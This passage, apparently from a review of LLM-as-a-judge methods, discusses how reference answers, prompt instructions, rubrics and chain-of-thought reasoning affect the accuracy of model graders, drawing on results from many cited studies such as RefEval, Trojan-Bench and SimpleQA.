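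Judging was easier than solving in math and harder in coding. Over all the questions the two were about equal, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge closely follows the ability to solve. But the percentages are not strictly comparable. A judge that picks an answer at random and keeps that choice when the answers are swapped scores 50%, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%, whereas guessing rarely solves a problem. The totals are therefore close partly because of how judging is scored, and the contrast between math and coding is more informative.

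Two other results support the link between solving and judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 45% of the pairs in a second set built from its own answers. The method selects questions that the model answers inconsistently, so a model judging its own pairs is tested on questions it has trouble answering consistently. Claude's pairs were somewhat harder for other judges too, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points. OpenAI's early reasoning model o3-mini reached 81% at its highest effort setting, well above every model in the table.

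The objection therefore holds for some questions, mostly in math. But a judge without a reference still needs to be able to do the task when checking an answer is no easier than finding one, as with the coding problems.

### What judges fall back on

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the claim that judges re-solve the question into a small probability model. A question has *k* possible answers. The judge privately solves it and is right with probability *c*, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. If the judge accepts a candidate answer only when it matches its own, then

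P(accept a correct answer) = *c*

P(accept a wrong answer) = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose a judge grades answers to a four-option question by solving it and accepting any answer that matches its own. If the judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, it accepts a correct answer 70% of the time and a given wrong answer 10% of the time. If it is right only 25% of the time, both rates are 25%, and its verdict carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

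For free-text answers, *k* is very large, so the model predicts that a judge almost never accepts a wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones. But in the MT-Bench test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt. The prediction failed because the model assumes that the judge's private solution is independent of the candidate answer, while a real judge reads the answer first and can be misled by its mistakes.

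*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct signs that judges rely on plausibility. In math tasks, the judges tended to favor stronger models' answers even when those answers were wrong. They could reliably identify which of two models was better on average, but using them to improve performance on the task largely failed. One would expect these results from a judge that recognizes the style of a competent solver but cannot check the individual answer.

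The researchers could also predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of the text, such as parts of speech. This evidence is limited, because correct and incorrect answers may differ in the same features. If they do, even a judge that checked every step would be partly predictable.

Judges seem to find their own wrong answers especially plausible. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written, and human-written references reduced the difference.

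### How far comparing replaces solving

Some of the gain from a reference-guided prompt could come from its instructions rather than the reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt fixed and inserting a reference from a different question. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a random one. It was 0.61 with GPT-4o's own solutions, which humans had checked, and 0.69 with human references. The last two do not differ significantly. Most of the gain came from the content of the reference, and its correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. Having people check a model's solutions may be enough, and it is cheaper than having them write new ones.

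Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some skill. When the researchers picked the answer in each pair whose text was more similar to the human reference, the best similarity measure reached a kappa of 0.38. With the same references, the weakest LLM judge reached 0.50 and the best reached 0.87. Modern judges can be very good at this comparison when the reference is a short, verified answer, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found with very hard questions.

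The judge must also use the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often failed to grade by the false reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge's own knowledge can therefore interfere with comparing an answer to the reference, as well as make the comparison unnecessary.

Comparison works less well when a question has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries of articles. A judge given a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given neither. A judge given both scored 0.618 and appeared to rely mainly on the reference. A reference summary covers only part of the article, so the judge without the article reported true sentences as unsupported when the reference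 left them out. But in an exploratory run on questions with a single correct answer, a judge with only the reference caught 88% of false answers, slightly more than the 85% it caught with the source material.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to compare with a reference because many have no final answer, and a valid proof can take a different route from the reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a test called Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76.

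Models graded the proofs either "blind", with only the problem and the proof, or with a reference solution and a marking scheme as well. The table shows eight of the models, with each grade averaged over 16 attempts. The last two columns show how many points too high or too low the grades were on average.

| Model | Kappa, blind | Kappa, both aids | Average error, blind | Average error, both aids |
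|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.42 | 0.69 | −1.46 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.68 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.85 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.63 | +0.98 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.08 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.10 | +1.83 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.92 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.92 |

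No model scored above 0.53 when grading blind. This fits the argument that the judge may lack the knowledge it needs, since a blind judge has to find a proof while grading one. With both aids, the best model reached 0.69, just under the 0.70 that some testing specialists accept for automated scoring and further below the agreement between the two experts. The set is small, so minor differences between models mean little, and the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

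The lower half of the table is harder to reconcile with the argument. Four models graded worse with more information because they became far too generous. For one proof that deserved 0 points, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 points without either aid and listed six major problems, including a fundamental misunderstanding of the graph on which the proof depends. With both aids, it gave the full 7 points in all 16 attempts and described the same graph as "a viable reformulation".

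Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the marking scheme. They say weaker graders check its items one at a time and award points for the right keywords, such as the name of a theorem, even when an earlier error has made that step worthless. They describe the affected models as small, but Kimi-K2.5 is very large, so size may not be the cause. The study always added the reference and the marking scheme together, so its results don't show which one caused the problem.

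The way the researchers made the Trojan-Bench proofs probably contributed too. Each flawed proof is an edited version of a correct one, so it resembles the reference far more than an ordinary failed attempt would, and a superficial comparison will find a match almost everywhere. The same two aids lowered Qwen3.5-27B's kappa by 0.16 on Trojan-Bench but raised it from 0.49 to 0.80 on ProofBench, where language models wrote the proofs themselves. A reference seems to help least when a wrong answer closely resembles it, although the settings were not identical, since the ProofBench runs apparently had reasoning turned off.

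## Telling the judge how to use the reference

If a prompt includes a reference answer but no instructions for using it, the judge might check the candidate's facts against the reference, favor whichever answer sounds more like it, or barely use it. For the book order, a reference total of 280 dollars leaves little doubt about what to compare. But when the reference is a letter or summary, it is only one of many good answers, and the judge has to decide which of its features matter.

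### An experiment with eleven judges

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these instructions matter, mostly on open-ended requests. Eleven open-weight models judged pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4o, which the researchers considered stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over the two.

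Four of their prompts matter most here:

- **Ref-Free** contains no reference. The researchers wrote it as a strong baseline.
- **LLMBar-Ref** takes an older prompt and adds a reference, with almost no guidance on its use.
- **RefMatch** asks which answer is more similar to the reference.
- **RefEval** asks which answer follows the user's instruction better, and explains how to use the reference to decide.

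The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show inter-judge agreement, averaged over all pairs of judges.

| Dataset | Pairs | Ref-Free | LLMBar-Ref | RefMatch | RefEval | Agreement, Ref-Free | Agreement, RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 81.0 | 85.3 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
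| MT-Bench | 200 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 411 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| HREF | 355 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 81.8 |
| Average | | 73.7 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 81.4 |

On average, giving the judge a reference with little guidance on how to use it did no better than a good prompt without a reference. RefEval did better than both on every dataset. Its accuracy gains over Ref-Free were largest on HREF and on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or neat formatting. On LLMBar-Adversarial, accuracy rose by 7 points but agreement rose by only 2.

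### RefEval's instructions one by one

RefEval first tells the judge that the reference is effective, factually correct and an example of following the instruction successfully. Six points follow, some of which also appear in Ref-Free:

| Instruction to the judge | Also in Ref-Free? |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark an answer down if it contains unrelated information or misses a requirement. | Yes |
| 2. Check for factual errors, especially in numbers, by comparing the answer with the reference. | Yes, but without the comparison |
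| 3. Expect a brief answer with no explanation, unless the user asked for one. | Yes |
| 4. Work out how the reference succeeds, then compare how closely each answer matches it. | No |
| 5. Discourage content that goes beyond the reference. | No |
| 6. Ignore the order of the answers. | Yes |

The second point makes the reference a source of facts. The fourth makes it a model of a good answer but leaves the judge some freedom, because it does not define a close match. The fifth limits how much an answer may contain. This helps when a padded answer competes with a concise one, but it could penalize a correct addition that the reference omits.

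RefEval requires the judge to return only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", so its gain does not come from written reasoning. Asking for reasoning did not help elsewhere in the experiment either. The older LLMBar prompt without a reference scored 72.3%, and a version that asked for a brief explanation first scored 71.2%. RefMatch scored 77.7%, and a variant with brief reasoning scored 76.2%.

### What the comparison isolates

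RefEval's lead of 5.4 points over Ref-Free cannot come from the rules on brevity or the general check for factual errors, because both prompts contain them. But RefEval adds both the reference and the instructions for using it, so this comparison does not separate their effects. The 5.1-point gap between RefEval and LLMBar-Ref does not isolate the effect of the instructions either. Both prompts include a reference, but their other criteria differ, including how firmly they require brevity and factual checks.

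A variant called RefEval-Rules allows a closer comparison. Its rules are much like those of LLMBar-Ref, but it also tells the judge to use the reference to see what a successful answer looks like, then judge whether each candidate is similarly effective. It scored 75.2%, against 74.0% for LLMBar-Ref. The comparison is still imperfect because RefEval-Rules calls the reference "ground-truth", while LLMBar-Ref attributes it to a strong AI assistant. The older prompt scored 72.3% without a reference, so adding the reference raised the score by about 1.7 points, and adding the general instruction raised it by another 1.2.

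Most of RefEval's advantage must therefore come from its more specific wording, its other criteria, or how these interact with the reference. Testing a prompt that adds a bare reference to Ref-Free's criteria would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The 6.8-point gain in the paper's introduction is over the older LLMBar prompt, so it includes the effect of better criteria.

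Shi and colleagues say that earlier reference-based prompts gave limited guidance, but one of those they tested, HREF-Ref, tells the judge three times to compare the answers with the reference. It scored 74.8%, only 2.3 points above the same prompt without a reference. It also asks the judge which answer it prefers "based on your aesthetics", and the reference offers no standard for that. On MT-Bench, the version of HREF-Ref without a reference scored 76.5%, almost the same as RefEval.

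### Which judges gain, and from which references

Weaker judges tended to gain the most. Mistral-Nemo rose from 63.7% with Ref-Free to 73.2% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B was nearly unchanged (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. The published figures for individual judges average 75.8% with Ref-Free and 80.0% with RefEval, a gain of 4.2 points rather than 5.4.

When GPT-4o was the judge and used its own references, it scored 86.8% with Ref-Free, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. RefMatch made the strongest judge worse, perhaps because the judge had to prefer whatever resembled its own answer, including any flaws.

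Better references helped GPT-4o a little more. On LLMBar-Adversarial, its accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs, after an expert edited 23 of the references. All 23 were for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the edits could hardly have lowered its accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B was about as accurate with references from a weak model, Tulu-2-7B, as it was without any (83.4% and 83.2% on four of the datasets).

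The method also worked for pointwise judging. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The eleven judges' average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. Here too, the two prompts had somewhat different criteria.

Using several references added little. RefEval's accuracy on four datasets rose from 78.2% to 78.9% when each judge compared a pair several times, with a reference from a different model each time, and the majority decided. Putting three references into one prompt did not help. A prompt that asked for overall similarity to all three scored 76.2%, and one that asked for the best match with any one of them scored 74.8%, compared with 76.5% for a similar matching prompt with a single reference.

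Shi and colleagues also used the prompts in training. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 requests. The model then wrote five answers to each request, judged them in pairs, and learned to prefer its best answer to its worst. It scored 67.5 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat requests, when the judging prompt was Ref-Free, and 73.1 when it was RefEval with DeepSeek's answers as references. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.1 with Ref-Free and 70.0 with RefEval. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.9 and 2.3 points. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, so these scores do not show how much people would like the answers.

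### Graders for short factual answers

If a question has one short answer, the instructions can be much narrower. The grader finds the candidate's final answer, checks whether it is equivalent to the reference, and returns a label that the prompt defines. It should not solve the problem itself, because a wrong solution could lead it to overrule the reference.

The grading prompt published with Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions, follows this pattern closely. The grader first extracts the final answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether that answer differs meaningfully from the reference, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for another answer. Finally, it says yes or no to whether the answer matches the reference, and it may accept a small margin of error in numerical answers.

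SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, uses three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third label separates questions a model declines to answer from those it gets wrong. The judge's prompt explains examples of each label and gives rules for borderline cases. A wrong statement is still incorrect if the model adds "I think". A number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is "120k", then "115k" and "124k" are correct and "113k" is incorrect.

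Some researchers keep this wording and change only the grader. *SealQA* (2025) uses it with GPT-4o mini, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) with GPT-5-mini. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, revised the wording after running the grader ten times on each answer at a high temperature and reading the answers whose labels varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, vague refusals, and claims that the information could not be found.

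For numerical questions, Haas and colleagues replaced the rule on significant figures with an explicit range of accepted values. For instance, the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738 in the reference, and the grader accepts anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

Other prompts use the three labels but define them differently. Examples appear in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) and *Cortex* (October 2026), which shortens the SimpleQA prompt to a few lines.

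| Prompt | What makes an answer correct | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, original | It contains the full reference answer and nothing incorrect | Examples illustrate every label |
| *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* | It contains all important information and no contradiction | In retrieval tasks, a paraphrase is incorrect |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | It matches, implies or covers the reference | The grader ignores explanations |
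| *Cortex* | It gives the same information and adds no contradiction | An incomplete answer or an added false claim is incorrect |

SimpleQA thus has no single prompt in current use, and the choice of prompt can change a verdict. Suppose a model names the right person but adds a false explanation. The answer is marked correct if the grader ignores explanations, but incorrect under the original SimpleQA prompt and the one in *Cortex*. Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable, even if the questions and label names are the same.

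A form can make the grader's decisions more explicit. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), the grader first records whether the response commits to a single answer. If it does, the grader compares that answer with the references and assigns it a category, such as "coarser", "partial" or "different". For answers in these three categories, it then consults a factual note compiled from Wikipedia. The grader would presumably label "December" as coarser than "December 20", which records the kind of mismatch before anyone decides whether to accept the answer.

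### Instructions that compete with the reference

Extra guidance can also draw a judge away from the reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models, all now old, judge Mistral 7B's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Every prompt told the judge to decide whether the answer was correct by comparing it with the reference provided. The main prompt also asked for a brief explanation. A "detailed" version added that an answer is true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", which directs the judge to its own knowledge. The table shows the judges' agreement (kappa) with the majority verdict of three human annotators.

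| Judge | Main | Detailed | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Majority of the three | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The added definition lowered every judge's agreement with the humans. It also lowered agreement among the judges, from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.51. The open and closed prompts, shown in the last two columns, both drop the request for an explanation. They differ only in that the closed one tells the judge to choose "only" True or "only" False. Badshah and Sajjad conclude that this constraint helps. But with 100 answers, much of the difference between these two prompts could be chance, and so could some of the effect of the definition.

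Telling the judge to compare also helps little if the reference contains nothing to compare. For a question about what dreams reveal, the reference was "I have no comment". GPT-3.5 accepted a long answer about theories of dreaming, while Mistral 7B rejected it and wrote in its explanation that the reference gave it no basis for checking the answer.

### Judging in both orders and averaging

The order in which a prompt presents the candidate answer and the reference can affect a score even when the judge grades only the candidate. Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating AI systems, addresses this in its Answer Accuracy metric by judging twice. Two prompts present the answer and the reference in different orders, and each judgment gives 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. The library divides both scores by 4 and averages them:

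score = ½ (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

If the book-order answer with three correct subtotals and a wrong total received a 2 in one presentation order and a 4 in the other, its final score would be 0.75. The average hides this disagreement, so it is worth keeping both scores and reviewing the answers where they differ.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used this metric to test 54 models on 1,994 answers, most of them from systems that look up documents before answering. Three people also graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores of 36 models correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or higher. The highest kappa with the human graders was 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 between the humans. Some small models did much worse with the same references and instructions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.53, and Llama-3.2-1B was at chance level.

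These results show that the full procedure can match human graders on such questions. Han and colleagues report no scores from judging in only one order, so the results do not isolate the effect of the second judgment.

### Comparing for correctness or for likeness

An answer can be correct without resembling the reference, so a prompt should specify whether the judge is to assess correctness or resemblance. In *AI University*, Faghih Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on material from an engineering course, then had GPT-4o compare its answers to 465 test questions with the original model's. GPT-4o judged the same answers under two prompts, the first favoring similar wording, structure and examples, and the second favoring accuracy, matching concepts and completeness.

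| GPT-4o's verdict | Likeness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model better | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| Original model better | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Both equally good | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Neither matches the reference | 45.4% | 20.9% |

The fine-tuned model won about as often under both prompts, but the original model won three times as often under the correctness prompt as under the likeness prompt. The likeness prompt suited part of the project's purpose, reproducing the course's style, but as a measure of correctness it would have greatly exaggerated the fine-tuned model's lead. GPT-4o had also written the references and the training examples in the same way, so fine-tuning had taught the model to write like the references.

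RefMatch avoids the crudest form of this problem by telling the judge to identify which aspects of the reference are essential to the user's instruction, and to disregard shared words or formatting that do not satisfy that instruction. RefEval was still more accurate on all five datasets. Marking schemes involve a similar choice, because a judge can apply them strictly or flexibly.

### Revising the instructions from checked cases

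Prompt writers can rarely foresee every borderline case, so they often add rules after people have checked some of the judge's verdicts. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *PromptOps*. Their judge scored an online shop's chatbot conversations for bias on a scale of 1 to 5 without a reference answer, so the experiment tests how to revise judging instructions in general, not instructions for using a reference.

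The system stores each of the judge's scores with the average score of three human annotators. At set points, it uses the stored cases to revise the prompt. In the simplest method, a stronger model uses some of these cases to write twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The system tests the candidates and the existing prompt on the same sample, then keeps the best. Other methods add rules or select scored conversations as examples.

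To test whether the revised prompts would keep working, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214 of 500. The table shows how much three of the methods reduced the mean absolute error compared with the original prompt, in one of three types of test. Negative numbers mean the revised prompt had a larger error.

| Method and judge | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
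|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics, GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| Rewritten prompt, then examples, GPT-5.4-nano | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| Added rules and examples, Gemma 4 | 59% | 31% | 51% |

In another type of test, the new rubrics more than doubled GPT-5.4-nano's error after the change, and the judge recovered only after the second revision that followed. Revising whenever recent errors passed a threshold worked better than revising on a fixed schedule. The most sensitive setting lowered the rubric method's average error over the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47 points but required more frequent revisions.

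Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become specialized to earlier cases, although they did not establish this as the cause. It is plausible because their default procedure drew on the cases since the previous revision to write each new one and tested candidate prompts on the batch before that, so older cases dropped out. A fixed set of varied, human-checked cases would test each new prompt more broadly. For a reference-guided judge, that set could include correct paraphrases, partial answers and answers that add a false claim.

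## Free-form reasoning before the verdict

RefEval's judges returned only a verdict. Many other prompts ask the judge to reason before giving its verdict, with an instruction such as "think step by step" or "begin with a short explanation". This written reasoning is called a chain of thought.

A language model generates text in small pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it. If a judge grading the book order first writes that 100, 90 and 90 make 280, it can use that sum in its verdict. A judge that must give its verdict immediately has no written intermediate results to use.

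The instruction "Think step by step" does not specify the steps. Given an answer that adds up prices, one judge might recalculate the total, another might check the prices but never add them up, and a third might praise the clear layout. Even if the prompt contains a reference, this instruction does not specify when the judge should consult it or what to look for. A prompt for step-by-step comparison specifies both in advance.

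Free-form reasoning can make a judge's verdicts worse. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. In the cases they read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something and changed little when the better answer was obvious. It hurt when the judge began to consider irrelevant factors.

### Removing the criteria, the reference and the reasoning

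In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) varied all three. They used BIGGEN-Bench, which has detailed handwritten criteria and covers nine kinds of task, including instruction following and tool use. The full prompt contained a full-mark reference answer, the quality to be judged and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge had to write detailed feedback based strictly on the criteria, then give a score. GPT-4o also scored the answers without writing any feedback. The table shows how well the average of five scores from the judge correlated with human scores.

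| Prompt contains | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning | Change | Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 | 0.346 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference for both judges, but each input could partly replace the other. Removing the reference lowered GPT-4o's direct correlation by only 0.023 when the criteria were present, but by 0.148 when they were absent. A judge can presumably infer some of the missing criteria from an answer identified as deserving full marks.

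Reasoning made almost no difference when GPT-4o had the criteria, and it helped most when GPT-4o had neither the criteria nor the reference. Reasoning may partly make up for missing guidance because the judge works out some criteria of its own before it scores. If so, it is a weaker substitute than either the reference or the criteria. Removing both lowered the direct correlation by 0.242, and reasoning recovered about a quarter of that loss. Restoring the reference alone recovered more than half, and restoring the criteria alone recovered about nine tenths.

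Reasoning also made the scores more consistent when the prompt gave the judge less information. With only the reference, Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4o's five scores was 0.818 for direct scoring and 0.909 with reasoning. On a second benchmark, EvalBiasBench, removing the reference lowered alpha for direct scoring from 0.855 to 0.647, while alpha with reasoning was 0.869 without the reference.

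Averaging several direct scores can help about as much as reasoning before scoring. With only the reference, a single direct score, generated without randomness, correlated with the human scores at 0.507. A single reasoned score reached 0.571, and the average of five direct scores reached 0.570. With neither aid, averaging helped less than reasoning, reaching 0.422 compared with 0.466 for a single reasoned score. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaged direct scores when the criteria are well defined. They also found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

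The evidence for the missing-specification reading is limited. Only GPT-4o scored answers both with and without reasoning, both judges date from 2024, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not check whether GPT-4o's feedback contained the criteria the prompt lacked.

### How reasoning can discard information

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Grading software usually keeps only the written score. If the probabilities are available, the software can instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which preserves slight preferences.

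Suppose a judge scores answers A and B separately, first directly and then after writing an explanation:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.3 |
| B, direct | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.7 |
| A, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7.0 |
| B, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7.0 |

In direct scoring, the judge's most likely score is 7 for both answers, but its average score is higher for A. When it reasons first, it describes each answer as sound with minor gaps. Almost any score other than 7 would then contradict that description, so the preference for A disappears.

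Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found this narrowing in real judges. They had judges score answers from 1 to 9, using RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a labeled winner. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores for an answer averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of four judges identified the winner when the researchers used weighted averages. In the last two columns, the judge saw both answers and picked one without scoring them.

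| Judge | Separate scores, reasoning | Separate scores, direct | Choice from pair, reasoning | Choice from pair, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

When the judges scored answers separately, all four did better without reasoning. The average gain from removing it was 6.5 points with weighted averages but only 1.4 points with the most likely score, which is consistent with reasoning doing harm by narrowing the range of scores. But the three small judges needed reasoning to choose between two answers. Without it, Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, did no better than chance.

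These results may be compatible with those of Yamauchi and colleagues, who found that reasoning did no harm when the prompt was complete. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per judgment, without randomness, so the score depended on a single line of reasoning. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five scores, each with its own feedback, which can restore some of the lost spread in scores. Wang and colleagues also requested only a short explanation, so their results provide little evidence about judges that reason at length.

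### Longer reasoning in a thinking mode

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched this mode on and off in three small Qwen 3 models and tested whether other aids could make up for its absence. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen 3 4B, on the four parts of RewardBench.

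| Prompt and mode | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Plain prompt, thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by more than 10 points, and the two smaller models gained about as much. Qwen 3 4B gained most on the reasoning part, from 77% to 96%. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, short explanations slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same part, from 88% to 87% with separate scores. The kind of reasoning probably explains much of this difference, because a judge that works through a math problem at length can find an error that it would miss in a brief comment. However, the two experiments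 also used different models and prompts.

Giving the non-thinking 4B model a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its performance by more than half as much as thinking did. On safety questions, a rubric helped more than thinking, both for this model and for Qwen 3 1.7B (84% with the rubric, 72% with thinking). The rubrics defined a proper refusal and penalized refusing harmless requests. A judge cannot deduce these policy choices by thinking longer. In the main comparison, the thinking judge received only the plain prompt, so the results do not show how much a reference or rubric would have helped it.

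Jayarao and colleagues also tried to sway Qwen 3 4B. They swapped the answers, padded the losing one, or added irrelevant claims, such as a statement that 90% of people preferred one answer. Across six such tests, the judge kept its verdict in about 91% of cases with thinking on and 85% with it off. The gain was largest for padding, where consistency rose from 74% to 83%.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that thinking helped most on math and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

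Newer models show the same pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B gained 17 to 18 points on both.

Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed options without writing any text. When GPT-5.6 supplied a short reference for each question, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 scored when it reasoned without a reference. So a judge that only compares final answers may not need written reasoning, although a model or person still has to produce the reference.

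The same method worked less well on RewardBench 2, which includes tasks without a single correct answer. The best decision model's score there fell from 87.0% to 81.8% when it used references and had to output only whether a response's final answer agreed with the reference.

### Different judges, different effects

The results for small and large judges suggest that the value of reasoning depends on the model. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open-weight judges score answers in 27 languages under up to nine kinds of prompt. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the judge first identified what the task required, then scored and explained each criterion, listed strengths and weaknesses, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

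The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the choice of prompt accounted for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between the two, so a prompt's effect depended mostly on which judge it was used with.

However, these figures cover all the prompts, and the clearest reversal came from translating the instructions into the language of the answer, not from asking for reasoning. Translation raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse by 0.32.

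The most direct evidence about chain of thought comes from Gemma, which gave correct math solutions an average of only 2.90 out of 5 with the plain prompt. Chain of thought raised its scores to about the level of the other judges, but other prompts had a similar effect, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Outside one translation dataset, the main experiment used only human-written reference answers, so it cannot show whether reasoning helps a judge catch wrong answers.

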